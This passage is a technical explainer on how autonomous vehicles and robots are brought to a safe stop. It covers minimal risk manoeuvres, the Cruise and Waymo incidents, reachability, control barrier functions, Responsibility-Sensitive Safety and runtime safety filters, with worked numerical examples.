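The finite time rules out circling the block forever in search of a parking spot, and the condition on the intermediate states rules out hitting a cyclist while pulling over. The damaged dynamics matter because, after a fault, a car may no longer be able to steer to a shoulder it could have reached a second earlier. $M$ should contain only places where the car can remain for a while, since after $T$ it will do nothing until help arrives.

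A careful operator checks, before anything breaks, that some sequence of actions would bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Brettin and colleagues apply this idea to remotely driven cars. Companies now choose where to operate these cars mainly by the quality of the mobile network, but nobody can guarantee a radio link. Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow remote driving only where the car could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link, using a system built solely for this purpose. If the connection failed halfway through a construction site, that system would have to stop the car among the cones and workers. The safety case would then depend on the car's ability to stop, which the manufacturer can test, rather than on the reliability of the network.

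### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped.

The car's collision detection software then classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side collision, so it started to pull over. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to roughly 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. According to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the car stopped because it detected a problem with the motion of its wheels, not because it recognised that a person was there. She survived with severe injuries.

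Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. The new version makes a car stay still after certain collisions instead of pulling over, as the old version would have.

The pullover would have reduced traffic risk by moving a stationary car out of a city lane at night. In the notation above, the car was heading for a state in $M$, but its path ran through $F$. The planner could not avoid this because its model of the scene did not include the person under the car. The car was already stationary when the software ordered the pullover, and the right action would have been to stay there.

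In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that heading for a minimal risk condition is an inadequate strategy in complex situations like this accident. The strategy depends on the car having enough information about its situation to determine which position is less risky. That information is least reliable after a collision, because the impact may have damaged sensors or moved a person out of their range. A careful human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see them would stay put and get out to look. Koopman considers Cruise's automated response after the collision too aggressive. He also criticizes the car's behavior before the collision, because a careful driver who saw a pedestrian being hit in the next lane would have reacted to that accident first.

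It makes sense to apply the permit logic of industrial robots to a driverless car after a collision, and let it move only on positive evidence that nobody is under it or against it. Failing to detect anyone would not be enough. Most side collisions leave nobody underneath, and a stationary car is also a hazard because it blocks a lane and can be hit from behind. But pulling over can kill someone the car has already injured, which is a far worse error than staying still unnecessarily.

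The draft of the UN's global technical regulation goes further by requiring "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers in the United States, supports the principle of limiting the harm from a collision but objects that this wording seems to assume an agent is close by, while emergency services in many parts of the country take much longer to arrive. The objection has some force, since a car that has stopped on a railway crossing, for instance, should not wait there for a police officer.

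### Who lets the car move again

A car that has stopped on the shoulder or in its lane must eventually leave. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or a human operator, on board or remote, confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The 2024 standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction. Kröger and Brettin looked for more detailed instructions in European, German, Swiss and American rules and found hardly any. If the cause can't be removed, for instance because a sensor has broken, the rules contain no instructions for getting the car off the road.

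Once the car has stopped, the remote operator has to work out what is happening inside and around it, decide whether the original cause has gone, and choose whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic or move it slowly to a better place. In Germany, the car proposes a manoeuvre and the operator checks it. The operator may have been idle for hours, may be looking after several cars at once and may be working from incomplete data. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. They think better automation could take over much of this work, but that outside help will remain indispensable at least in the early years.

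They also compiled nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop. Some affect a single car, such as a software error or a passenger who interferes with the controls. Others would affect every car in the area at about the same time, including flash ice, flooding, a long radio outage and a failure of the traffic management system. A radio outage would also cut the cars off from the people who are supposed to help.

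### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic signals across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

At some of the signals, however, cars asked a person to confirm their interpretation of the situation. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller. During the blackout, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service, had cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

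One car that waits 20 seconds at a junction for a human answer does little harm, because other drivers can go around it. This assumes that the road is clear enough for them to do so and that the answer will come soon. During the blackout, both assumptions failed at once across the whole fleet.

In a simple model of how quickly this can happen, a fleet of $N = 1{,}000$ cars has ten helpers who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer $h = 20$ requests a minute. On a normal day, each moving car sends a request once every 100 minutes, so the fleet produces ten requests a minute and half of the helpers' time is free.

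In a blackout, suppose that each moving car meets a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at one in ten. That makes $r = 0.05$ requests per car per minute, or 50 a minute for the fleet, and the queue grows. It stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the rest produce no more requests than the helpers can answer. The number of cars standing still is then about

$$W = N - \frac{h}{r} = 1{,}000 - \frac{20}{0.05} = 600$$

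More than half of the fleet is stationary, and each new request takes about half an hour to clear, even though every car is following a rule that works well on an ordinary day and requests help only once in 20 minutes of driving. The real situation could be worse than in the model, because stationary cars create congestion, which is harder for other cars to handle, so they request help too.

Neither staffing for the average day nor testing one car at a time protects against this. In a test of a single car at a dark signal, the helper would answer promptly. Multiplying the small risk of one stop by the expected number of stops would also miss the problem, because the risk of each stop depends on how many other cars have stopped nearby. In the formal version, whether a position belongs to $M$ depends on the rest of the fleet. A car standing in one lane of a junction may be acceptable until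 a second car stops in the other lane and a fire engine has to get through.

Kröger and Brettin mention a proposal to judge a minimal risk condition by how often cars resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves it. This would identify part of the problem, because during the blackout the cars' waits became more frequent and more obstructive, and took longer to resolve. They also mention a proposal for a "concerted" manoeuvre, in which several vehicles coordinate their stops. Cars could then avoid blocking both lanes of a street, if the link between them still works in the emergency.

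Waymo's main technical change was to send information about power outages to the whole fleet, so that a car can proceed more decisively when it meets a dark signal. It also said it was revising the confirmation procedure to suit the size of its fleet and updating its emergency plans. In the model, either halving the rate of requests or doubling the number of helpers reduces the number of stationary cars from 600 to 200. Fewer requests also cost less and don't depend on finding extra staff during a blackout. However, the car then makes more decisions without confirmation at the junctions where its designers once wanted it to ask.

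Improving one procedure won't cover every shared cause on Kröger and Brettin's list, so cars also need a sensible way to respond when remote support doesn't answer. Pulling over after a minute without an answer would at least clear the junction, if there is room at the kerb. In an October 2026 paper, the United Kingdom suggested that the UN working group might develop requirements for how a system should perform when it doesn't receive the remote support it expects.

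## Computing which control actions are safe

A driverless car can pull over or brake to a stop only while it still has room. Control engineers can calculate, for each state, which actions leave enough room. A simple example is a car driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance $d$ to the wall and its speed $v$. The controller chooses only the acceleration $a$, which is negative during braking, and the brakes can slow the car at up to $b = 6$ metres per second squared.

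### When a crash is already inevitable

Full braking from speed $v$ takes $v/b$ seconds and $v^2/(2b)$ metres. At 20 metres per second, the distance is 33.3 metres. A car travelling at this speed 30 metres from the wall will therefore hit it at about 6 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. Fraichard and Asama named such states in *Inevitable collision states*. Whatever the robot does from such a state, it eventually collides with a fixed or moving object.

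These states become much more common as speed rises. At 2 metres per second the car needs a third of a metre to stop, and at 40 it needs 133 metres. The calculation is harder in two dimensions, because a car may be able to swerve around a post but not around a house. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. The aeroplane may already be bound to crash when it enters, and even slightly earlier, once it can no longer turn away from the entrance.

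A controller that checks only the next step therefore detects the danger too late. Suppose it chooses an action every tenth of a second and rejects any that would put the car into the wall within that tenth. At 20 metres per second the car moves two metres per step, so the check rejects nothing until the wall is about two metres away. The car could stop in that distance only if it were going slower than 5 metres per second. Looking one second ahead isn't enough either. The car covers 17 metres in a second of full braking, so from 30 metres away the check approves a plan to brake even though the car can no longer stop in time.

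For a fixed wall, the car only needs to look ahead as far as its stopping time, here 3.3 seconds. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) shows that no fixed look-ahead is long enough in general once obstacles move. If a truck is coming towards the car at speed $v_b$, it will hit the car even if the car stops, so the car must also reverse and match the truck's speed. If the car can accelerate backwards as hard as it can brake, it needs an initial distance of $(v + v_b)^2/(2b)$ metres, or 52 metres for a truck moving at 5 metres per second.

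Fraichard also examined the collision avoidance methods of several museum tour guide robots and an automated wheelchair. Some of the methods treated walking people as stationary, and the wheelchair's method ignored collisions more than a certain time ahead. None could guarantee safety, yet the robots had operated in crowds for long periods without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectured that the people were avoiding the robots. If so, a good record in a museum is weak evidence that the same robot would avoid collisions among people who are not watching it.

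### The largest set that a controller can keep

For the car, the safe set $\Omega$ consists of the states in which it can still stop in time, $d \ge v^2/(2b)$, if stopping just as it touches the wall counts as safe. No state in $\Omega$ is a failure, and from each one some action keeps the car in $\Omega$, so a controller can keep it there forever.

Smaller sets can have both properties too. In their review *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out that a robot surrounded by fixed obstacles can remain safe by never moving, although customers may not want such a robot. They call any set with both properties a safe set, and $\Omega$ the maximal safe set. The union of two safe sets is also a safe set, because in each state the controller can follow the policy that works for a set containing that state. There is therefore a single largest safe set.

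A controller that stays inside an unnecessarily small set has to reject harmless actions, but even the largest set can be too small to be useful. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues observe that a robot in a crowd would have to stop and wait too often if it avoided every inevitable collision state. They instead let it accept a certain probability of collision, so safety is no longer guaranteed. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* concludes that no one can generally ensure safety forever in changing surroundings, though it does so in two special cases.

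### The reachability value function

The car's safe set fits into one formula, but most machines need a computer to find theirs. The standard method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from a margin $g(s)$, which measures how far the state $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For the car, $g$ is simply the distance to the wall. The value function is then

$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t)$$

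This is the smallest margin the car will have if it follows the best policy $\pi$ from now on. The best policy here is to brake fully, and the margin is smallest when the car has stopped, so $V = d - v^2/(2b)$. With 50 metres to go at 20 metres per second, $V$ is 16.7 metres, the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. With 30 metres to go at the same speed, $V$ is −3.3 metres.

At least one policy avoids failure forever if and only if $V(s) \ge 0$. The safe set is therefore the set of states that meet this condition, and the admissible actions are those that lead to such a state, so that $V(f(s,a)) \ge 0$. With 34 metres to go at 20 metres per second and a new decision every tenth of a second, the car must brake at between about 4 and 6 metres per second squared. If it coasted for that tenth of a second, it would have 32 metres left, which is too short a distance to stop in.

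To find $V$ without trying every possible future, the computer uses a recursive equation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives it in its simplest form:

$$V(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a)) \,\}$$

The smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest margin after the best next action, whichever is lower. The computer can set $V = g$ everywhere and then apply the right-hand side repeatedly. With one-second steps and the car 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, the first estimate of $V$ is 30, the present distance. Each round then looks one second further ahead. Full braking would leave the car 13 metres from the wall after one second, 2 metres after two, and 3 metres past the wall's position after three, so the estimate falls to 13, then 2, then −3, and settles at −3.3. It first becomes negative in the third round,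 which means that the car will crash even under full braking.

Wind, slopes and other vehicles also affect the next state. Engineers collect these influences in a disturbance $w$ and assume the worst:

$$V(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\ \max_{a} \min_{w} V(f(s,a,w)) \,\}$$

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One pilot steers away, and the calculation treats the other pilot as an opponent who knows the first pilot's current choice and responds in the most harmful way. Wind can be treated the same way, even though it doesn't respond to the pilot, because the guarantee has to cover whichever gust would be worst for the chosen action.

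*GUARDIAN* (2026) explains that, with disturbances, a negative value means that some sequence of them could cause a failure whatever the controller did. A crash is no longer certain, and an aircraft in such a state may still land safely if the wind stays light.

### Why grids run out of room

The usual way to compute $V$ is to divide the state space into a grid and store one number for each point. With 100 values for distance and 100 for speed, the grid for the car and the wall has 10,000 points. Each additional variable multiplies this by 100. Six variables need a trillion points, which take about four terabytes to store at four bytes each. Every round of the recursion also tries the possible actions and disturbances at every point. Ten variables would need 100 million times as many points as six.

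Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six continuous state variables, and *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives it as typically fewer than six. Two cars in ordinary traffic can exceed this limit, because each car has four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. An engineer can reduce the total from eight to five by using only the cars' relative position, relative heading and two speeds, but a third car raises it to nine.

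Some systems split into parts that a computer can solve separately. Bansal and colleagues report exact results this way for a ten-variable model of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four propellers. Neural networks can handle many more dimensions because they approximate $V$ without storing a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on test problems with up to 80 dimensions and applies its method to a small racing car whose sensors supply more than 16,000 numbers at a time.

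According to *ConDR* (2026), neural methods recover the exact value function only in the limit where their error vanishes over the whole state space. A real network may assign a positive value to some states from which failure is unavoidable, and a controller that relies on it would drive into them. *ConDR* therefore concludes that using a learned value function in a real control system requires some protection against these false negatives. High average accuracy isn't enough, because errors matter most at the boundary of the safe set, where the controller relies on $V$ to trigger braking.

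### Control barrier functions

Engineers can avoid computing $V$ if they can find a suitable function $h$ by other means and check it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define such a function by two conditions. It is zero or positive on the set that the controller should stay in and negative outside, and in every state some available action satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

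Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The simplest choice multiplies $h$ by a constant, also written $\alpha$. Then $h$ can fall quickly while it is large, but the maximum rate at which it can fall shrinks as it approaches zero, and at zero it cannot fall at all. If $h$ starts at $h_0$, it stays at or above $h_0 e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative.

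For the car, take $h = d - v^2/(2b)$. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $a$, so

$$\dot h = -v - \frac{va}{b}$$

The condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ then becomes $va/b \le \alpha h - v$. While the car is moving, this gives an upper limit on its acceleration:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At $d = 50$ metres and $v = 20$ metres per second, $h$ is 16.7 metres. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the limit is −3.5 metres per second squared, so the car has to brake. With $\alpha = 1.5$ per second, the limit is +1.5 metres per second squared, so the car may coast or speed up slightly. Both settings are safe, but only the second allows coasting. As $h$ approaches zero, the limit approaches $-b$ under either setting, so the car is braking fully by the time it has no room to spare.

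The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early the car has to react. At 20 metres per second, it may coast until 73 metres from the wall with $\alpha = 0.5$, and until 47 metres with $\alpha = 1.5$. The physical limit is 33 metres. A low $\alpha$ leaves more room for errors but restricts the car more. A barrier function may therefore reject a safe action because it approaches the limit faster than the designer wanted. Some earlier versions of the method required that $h$ never fall, which would force the car in this example to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall.

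The condition permits a range of accelerations, and the controller can choose the one closest to its original command. Finding $h$ is the difficult part. The obvious choice, $h = d$, doesn't work directly because its rate of change is $-v$, regardless of the current braking. Ames and colleagues describe an extension that also constrains how that rate changes.

They also describe a way to construct $h$ from an evasive manoeuvre. The designer picks a manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines $h$ as the smallest margin that would occur if the machine carried it out from the present state. For the car this gives $d - v^2/(2b)$, the same as $V$, because full braking is the car's best manoeuvre. With gentler braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car would need 66.7 metres to stop, so $h$ would be negative at 50 metres and the barrier would exclude a state from which the car could easily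 stop by braking fully. Excluding such states is often acceptable, because simulating one known manoeuvre is much easier than searching for the best one.

A plausible rule can also fail the test. Drivers often learn to leave a gap of two seconds, which suggests $h = d - 2v$. At 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the wall, this $h$ is zero, so the car must keep it from falling. That requires braking at 10 metres per second squared, but the brakes can provide only 6. The car could still stop in time, but it could not keep the two-second gap, so this $h$ is not a valid barrier function for a car approaching a wall. Hsu and colleagues describe finding valid barrier functions as an open research problem, especially for complex robots that share their space with others.

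### How errors shrink the safe set

The figure of 33.3 metres applies when the controller has exact values for the distance and speed and the brakes respond at once with full force. A designer who can't rely on these conditions has to leave more room.

| What the designer allows for | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.3 m |
| True distance up to 1 m shorter and true speed up to 0.5 m/s higher than measured | 36.0 m |
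| A downhill slope that takes up to 0.5 m/s² off the braking | 36.4 m |
| A delay of 0.5 s before the brakes act | 43.3 m |
| A wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s² | 50.0 m |
| All of these together | 71.3 m |

Together, the four allowances more than double the stopping distance, and they add more than the sum of their separate additions. A wet road, for example, makes every other error add more distance, because the car needs more room to lose each extra metre per second. At 50 metres the car had 16.7 metres to spare, but with all four allowances it is 21 metres short.

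Some barrier functions tolerate small disturbances without such a calculation. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat enlarged version of the intended set. The enlarged set must not include the wall, so the designer still has to place the intended set's boundary some way in front of the wall. Ames and colleagues add that a valid barrier function can bring a system back after noise has pushed it out of the set. This requires an available action that returns the system to the set, and the car has none because it can't brake hard enough. At 30 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula requires braking at 6.5 metres per second squared, which is more than the car can achieve.

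The safe set can also change suddenly. Zheng and colleagues distinguish an obstructed view from a loss of grip. If a parked van hides a crosswalk, the car responds to its brakes as before, but it has to allow for a pedestrian behind the van, which rules out states that were acceptable on an open road. On ice, the obstacles are the same, but the car responds differently to its brakes.

If the controller doesn't detect the ice, its calculation won't keep the car safe. Suppose the road allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared, but the controller still assumes 6. When the car is 50 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, the controller uses that figure and correctly calculates a margin of 16.7 metres. The car actually needs 100 metres to stop, so even if it brakes immediately, it hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

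A controller can check for such errors by comparing its predictions with what happens. Bansal and colleagues describe a system that also switches to its safety controller when observations reduce confidence in the model. The system used a crude model of a quadrotor, and in experiments the quadrotor learned to fly without crashing and retreated from a strong disturbance that the researchers introduced. The controller of the car on ice could detect weak brakes in the same way, but only after the car has started to brake, when it may be too late.

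### A distance rule for traffic

Other drivers' behavior is harder to bound than wind or friction. If the calculation treats all of them as opponents, a car in traffic has practically no safe states. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car surrounded by others on a motorway. It cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

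The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a developer of driver assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a less demanding guarantee. Under their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car has to avoid causing accidents and to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The idea comes from the legal duty of care. RSS turns it into formulas, the best known of which sets the minimum distance to a car ahead:

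$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_r\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_r\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_f$. The rear car takes up to $\rho$ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to $a_r$ during that time, and then brakes at at least $b_r$. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, explains that the rule allows for response time because no real car could follow it otherwise.

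Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a_r = 2$, $b_r = 6$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car then needs 47 metres to stop in the worst case, and the front car needs at least 25, so the minimum distance between them is 22 metres. If the front car were replaced by a wall, which doesn't move, the rear car would have to keep the full 47 metres.

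Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rule works. While the gap is at least $d_{\min}$, the rear car may drive as it likes. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking within $\rho$ seconds and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Each episode therefore ends without a collision, in a state where the same argument applies again. The rule also avoids the grid problem. A car can calculate its limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest, so ten neighbours require ten short calculations.

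Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car would need 27 metres and may be 5 metres short. A higher $b_f$ covers more cases but requires longer gaps, and an infinite one would require enough room to stop even if the front car stopped instantly. They want regulators to set these numbers. This makes sense because the numbers determine how much risk other people on the road must accept for smoother traffic, and a manufacturer shouldn't decide that alone.

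*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), by Philip Koopman and his co-authors, raises a more practical objection. To use the formula, a car needs correct values for its own state, the front car's state, the shape of the road and the conditions on it. These vary, and the car may misjudge the conditions. Suppose ice under the rear car halves its braking to 3 metres per second squared, while the front car is on dry asphalt. The minimum distance then rises from 22 to 59 metres. A car that always assumed ice would constantly leave a gap that other drivers would move into, but one that never assumed it would be unsafe on icy roads. Koopman and his co-authors found it difficult to ensure safety in varying conditions while leaving the car enough freedom to drive.

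Different situations also need different proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules for cars travelling in the same direction separately from those for cars driving towards each other, and it assumes that a car comes to a full stop before changing direction. A car that relies on these proofs has to recognise which one applies, and sensor errors can make it choose the wrong one.

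*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run part of their driving software on remote computers. If the network connection increased the response time from half a second to one second, the 22 metres in the example would become 36.

RSS guarantees less than a reachability calculation does. A car that follows RSS perfectly can still be in a fatal crash, but only one that someone else caused. There would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, but human drivers may not follow the rules.

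### What the calculation needs

Reachability and barrier functions need the same four kinds of information:

- A state that the controller can measure. The car needs its distance and speed, with a known limit on the error.
- A model of how the state responds to actions, such as how strongly the car slows when it brakes.
- A failure set that someone has written down. "Don't hit the wall" is easy to express as $d < 0$, and "don't frighten the passengers" is not.
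- A bound on disturbances. If anything at all may happen next, no state is safe.

When designers can't bound the disturbances, they can sometimes estimate their probabilities and limit the chance of failure instead. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where occasional failures may be acceptable. They warn that for a car, such an assessment can leave out extreme events because they are rare.

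If a language model directs a machine, the model's mistakes become part of the disturbance. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend letting the model choose only goals and limits, such as a car's target speed, while a fast conventional controller handles the braking. Otherwise, a car moving at 72 kilometres per hour would travel 40 metres while a model took two seconds to answer. Du and Chan treat this wait as a delay, and a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance that is probably no larger than some bound. They present the result as a template rather than a theorem, because designers have to justify the bound for each system. That may be difficult, since a model can output 200 kilometres per hour instead of 20 by adding one extra zero. A range check on the target speed would catch this error, but not a target of 80 on a street where 30 is safe.

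For a software agent, the calculation works best when the task is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a shopping assistant must keep at least 1,000 dollars in an account that holds 1,500, and charges totaling up to 200 dollars may still arrive. It can safely spend up to 300 dollars. An agent that answers a company's email can't calculate which replies are safe in this way. It lacks information about what the recipients have already heard and how they will react, nobody has listed every harmful reply, and the next message may contain any text. Some researchers therefore replace the missing equations with estimates by training value functions and barriers on examples of a model's text.

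## Overriding a controller before it causes harm

Once engineers can calculate which actions are safe, they can let almost any controller steer a machine, even a neural network that nobody fully understands. A safety filter between the controller and the motors checks every command and overrides only the unsafe ones.

### One cycle through a safety filter

Hsu and colleagues found that filters with very different mathematics share three parts. A monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe. A fallback policy, such as full braking, can keep the machine safe. An intervention rule determines what the motors receive when the monitor rejects an action.

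The car from the previous section is 35.5 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and needs 33.3 metres to stop. To save time, its main controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The monitor predicts that a tenth of a second later the car would be 33.5 metres from the wall, travelling at 20.2 metres per second, and would need 34.0 metres to stop, so it rejects the command. The fallback policy, full braking, would still stop the car before the wall.

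The next step depends on the intervention rule. One rule switches to the fallback, so the car brakes fully. Another applies the safe acceleration closest to the original command, which is about 0.5. This interferes less at first but uses up the car's remaining margin, so the car has to brake fully in the next cycle.

Hsu and colleagues express the monitor as a function $\Delta(s,a)$ of the state and the proposed action. For a fallback policy $\pi_b$, it has to satisfy

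$$\Delta(s,a) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s \notin F \ \text{ and } \pi_b \text{ avoids } F \text{ forever from } f(s,a)$$

A monitor may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an action after which the fallback would fail. If a proposed action fails the check and the fallback passes it, the intervention rule must block the proposed action.

If the machine starts in a state where the fallback passes, these conditions keep it safe forever, whatever the main controller commands. Each action the filter allows leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the filter always has at least one safe action available. It may never need to use the fallback, but it must keep that option available. The proof relies on the model $f$ and on the assumed limits on disturbances, so the guarantee would not hold if there were undetected ice on the road.

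### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture intervenes by switching between two complete controllers. The main controller is capable but too complicated to verify. The backup is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and its only function may be to bring the machine to safety.

The backup controller must take over while the machine is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which that controller can keep the machine safe. This region can be smaller than the safe set, as with a car whose backup controller brakes only gently.

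*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to recognise the edge of the region. Engineers can calculate the region in advance, which leaves the onboard computer little to do, but the calculation becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the onboard computer can simulate the backup controller in every cycle, starting from the predicted next state. A simulation can account for a new obstacle immediately, but its errors tend to grow the further ahead it runs.

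Simplex is attractive mainly because it makes verification easier. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need some 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so nobody can establish such a rate for a neural network by test flights alone. With Simplex, engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, and they don't have to repeat this work whenever someone retrains the network.

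Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. ASTM International's standard F3269 covers its use in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition follows the Simplex pattern and allows several recovery functions side by side, such as one to avoid the ground, one to avoid other aircraft and one to stay out of no-fly zones. The second edition also allows filters that correct commands without switching controllers.

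Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. If a drone's main controller keeps steering it toward the ground, the filter might prevent a crash, but the drone would never deliver a parcel.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch discards the whole command, including the parts that were safe. Minimal correction keeps as much of it as possible. With a control barrier function $h$, the filter solves this problem in every cycle:

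$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in U}\ \tfrac12 \lVert a - a_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(p(s) + q(s)\,a\big) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

Here $a_{\text{des}}$ is the command from the main controller, and $U$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out. The machine's state changes at the rate $p(s) + q(s)\,a$, where $p$ is the part that doesn't depend on the command and $q$ describes the command's effect. The left side of the constraint is therefore $\dot h$, and the constraint is the barrier condition from the previous section.

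The objective is quadratic in $a$ and the constraint is linear, so this is a quadratic program if the motor limits are also linear. Computers can solve small quadratic programs within each control cycle. If the original command satisfies the constraint, the solution is that command.

Suppose a drone follows velocity commands exactly and must not cross a virtual fence 2 metres away. Let $h$ be its distance to the fence and let $\alpha$ multiply $h$ by 0.5 per second, so at this distance the drone may approach the fence at no more than 1 metre per second. The main controller commands 3 metres per second towards the fence and 4 metres per second along it. The closest permitted command is 1 metre per second towards the fence and 4 along it. The drone therefore keeps all of its speed along the fence, which it would lose if a fallback stopped it.

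*Safety with Agency* (2025) applies minimal correction to people, using AI-assisted motor racing as its example. The filter changes a driver's steering and pedal commands as little as possible and needs no explicit model of the driver's intent.

Making a minimal correction requires a measure of how far apart two actions are. There is an obvious measure for velocities but not for sentences. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that changes its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl because the user might otherwise get hurt. A reader can see that this is a small change, but a program would need a definition of "small" before it could search for the smallest change that makes the advice safe.

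### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive filter accepts an action only if it can find a complete plan that would bring the machine to safety afterwards. The plan must end in a backup set $B$ of states where the machine can stay. For a car, this could be standing still in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circles it can fly repeatedly, and for a spacecraft they suggest safe orbits.

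The filter can combine this requirement with minimal correction by searching for a sequence of $N$ actions that solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_k \notin F \ \text{ for } 0 \le k < N, \qquad s_N \in B$$

Only the first action has to resemble the original command, because the rest are for emergencies. The filter sends $a_0$ to the motors and stores $a_1, \dots, a_{N-1}$.

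In the next cycle the filter searches again. This search may fail because the computer runs out of time or the program finds no solution. But the filter still has the stored plan, which starts from the state the machine has just reached. It can send $a_1$ now, $a_2$ in the following cycle, and so on until the machine arrives in $B$. If a later search succeeds, the new plan replaces the old one and the machine continues its task.

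Suppose a delivery robot moves at 2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and searches for a plan ten times a second. Whenever it accepts an action that maintains its speed, it also stores 20 braking commands. If its planning software then freezes, the robot carries out these commands in order and stops after two seconds and two metres, in a place it has already checked. The program that sends the stored commands must keep running, so it should be separate from the planning software.

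The backup plan can come from an unverified controller, such as a neural network, because the filter checks each plan before relying on it. If a plan fails the check, the filter uses the last one that passed. Designers can therefore use a more skilful fallback, which typically leaves the main controller more freedom than a simple one would.

The argument fails if the machine ends up somewhere other than predicted. If a gust pushed a drone half a metre sideways, for example, the stored commands would take it along an unchecked path. One remedy is tube-based model predictive control. The filter plans a path with a margin around it wide enough to contain every deviation the assumed disturbances could cause, and a second controller steers the machine back towards the planned path.

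Hsu and colleagues also describe a filter for a robot exploring a building without a map. The filter allows a movement only if the robot could then stop within the space that its sensors have already found to be empty. If the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared and detects 4 metres of clear corridor, it may travel at up to 4 metres per second. As long as nothing around the robot moves, the known empty space can only grow, so the old stopping plan stays valid. The plan may become unsafe if somebody walks out of a side room.

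### Automatic ground collision avoidance

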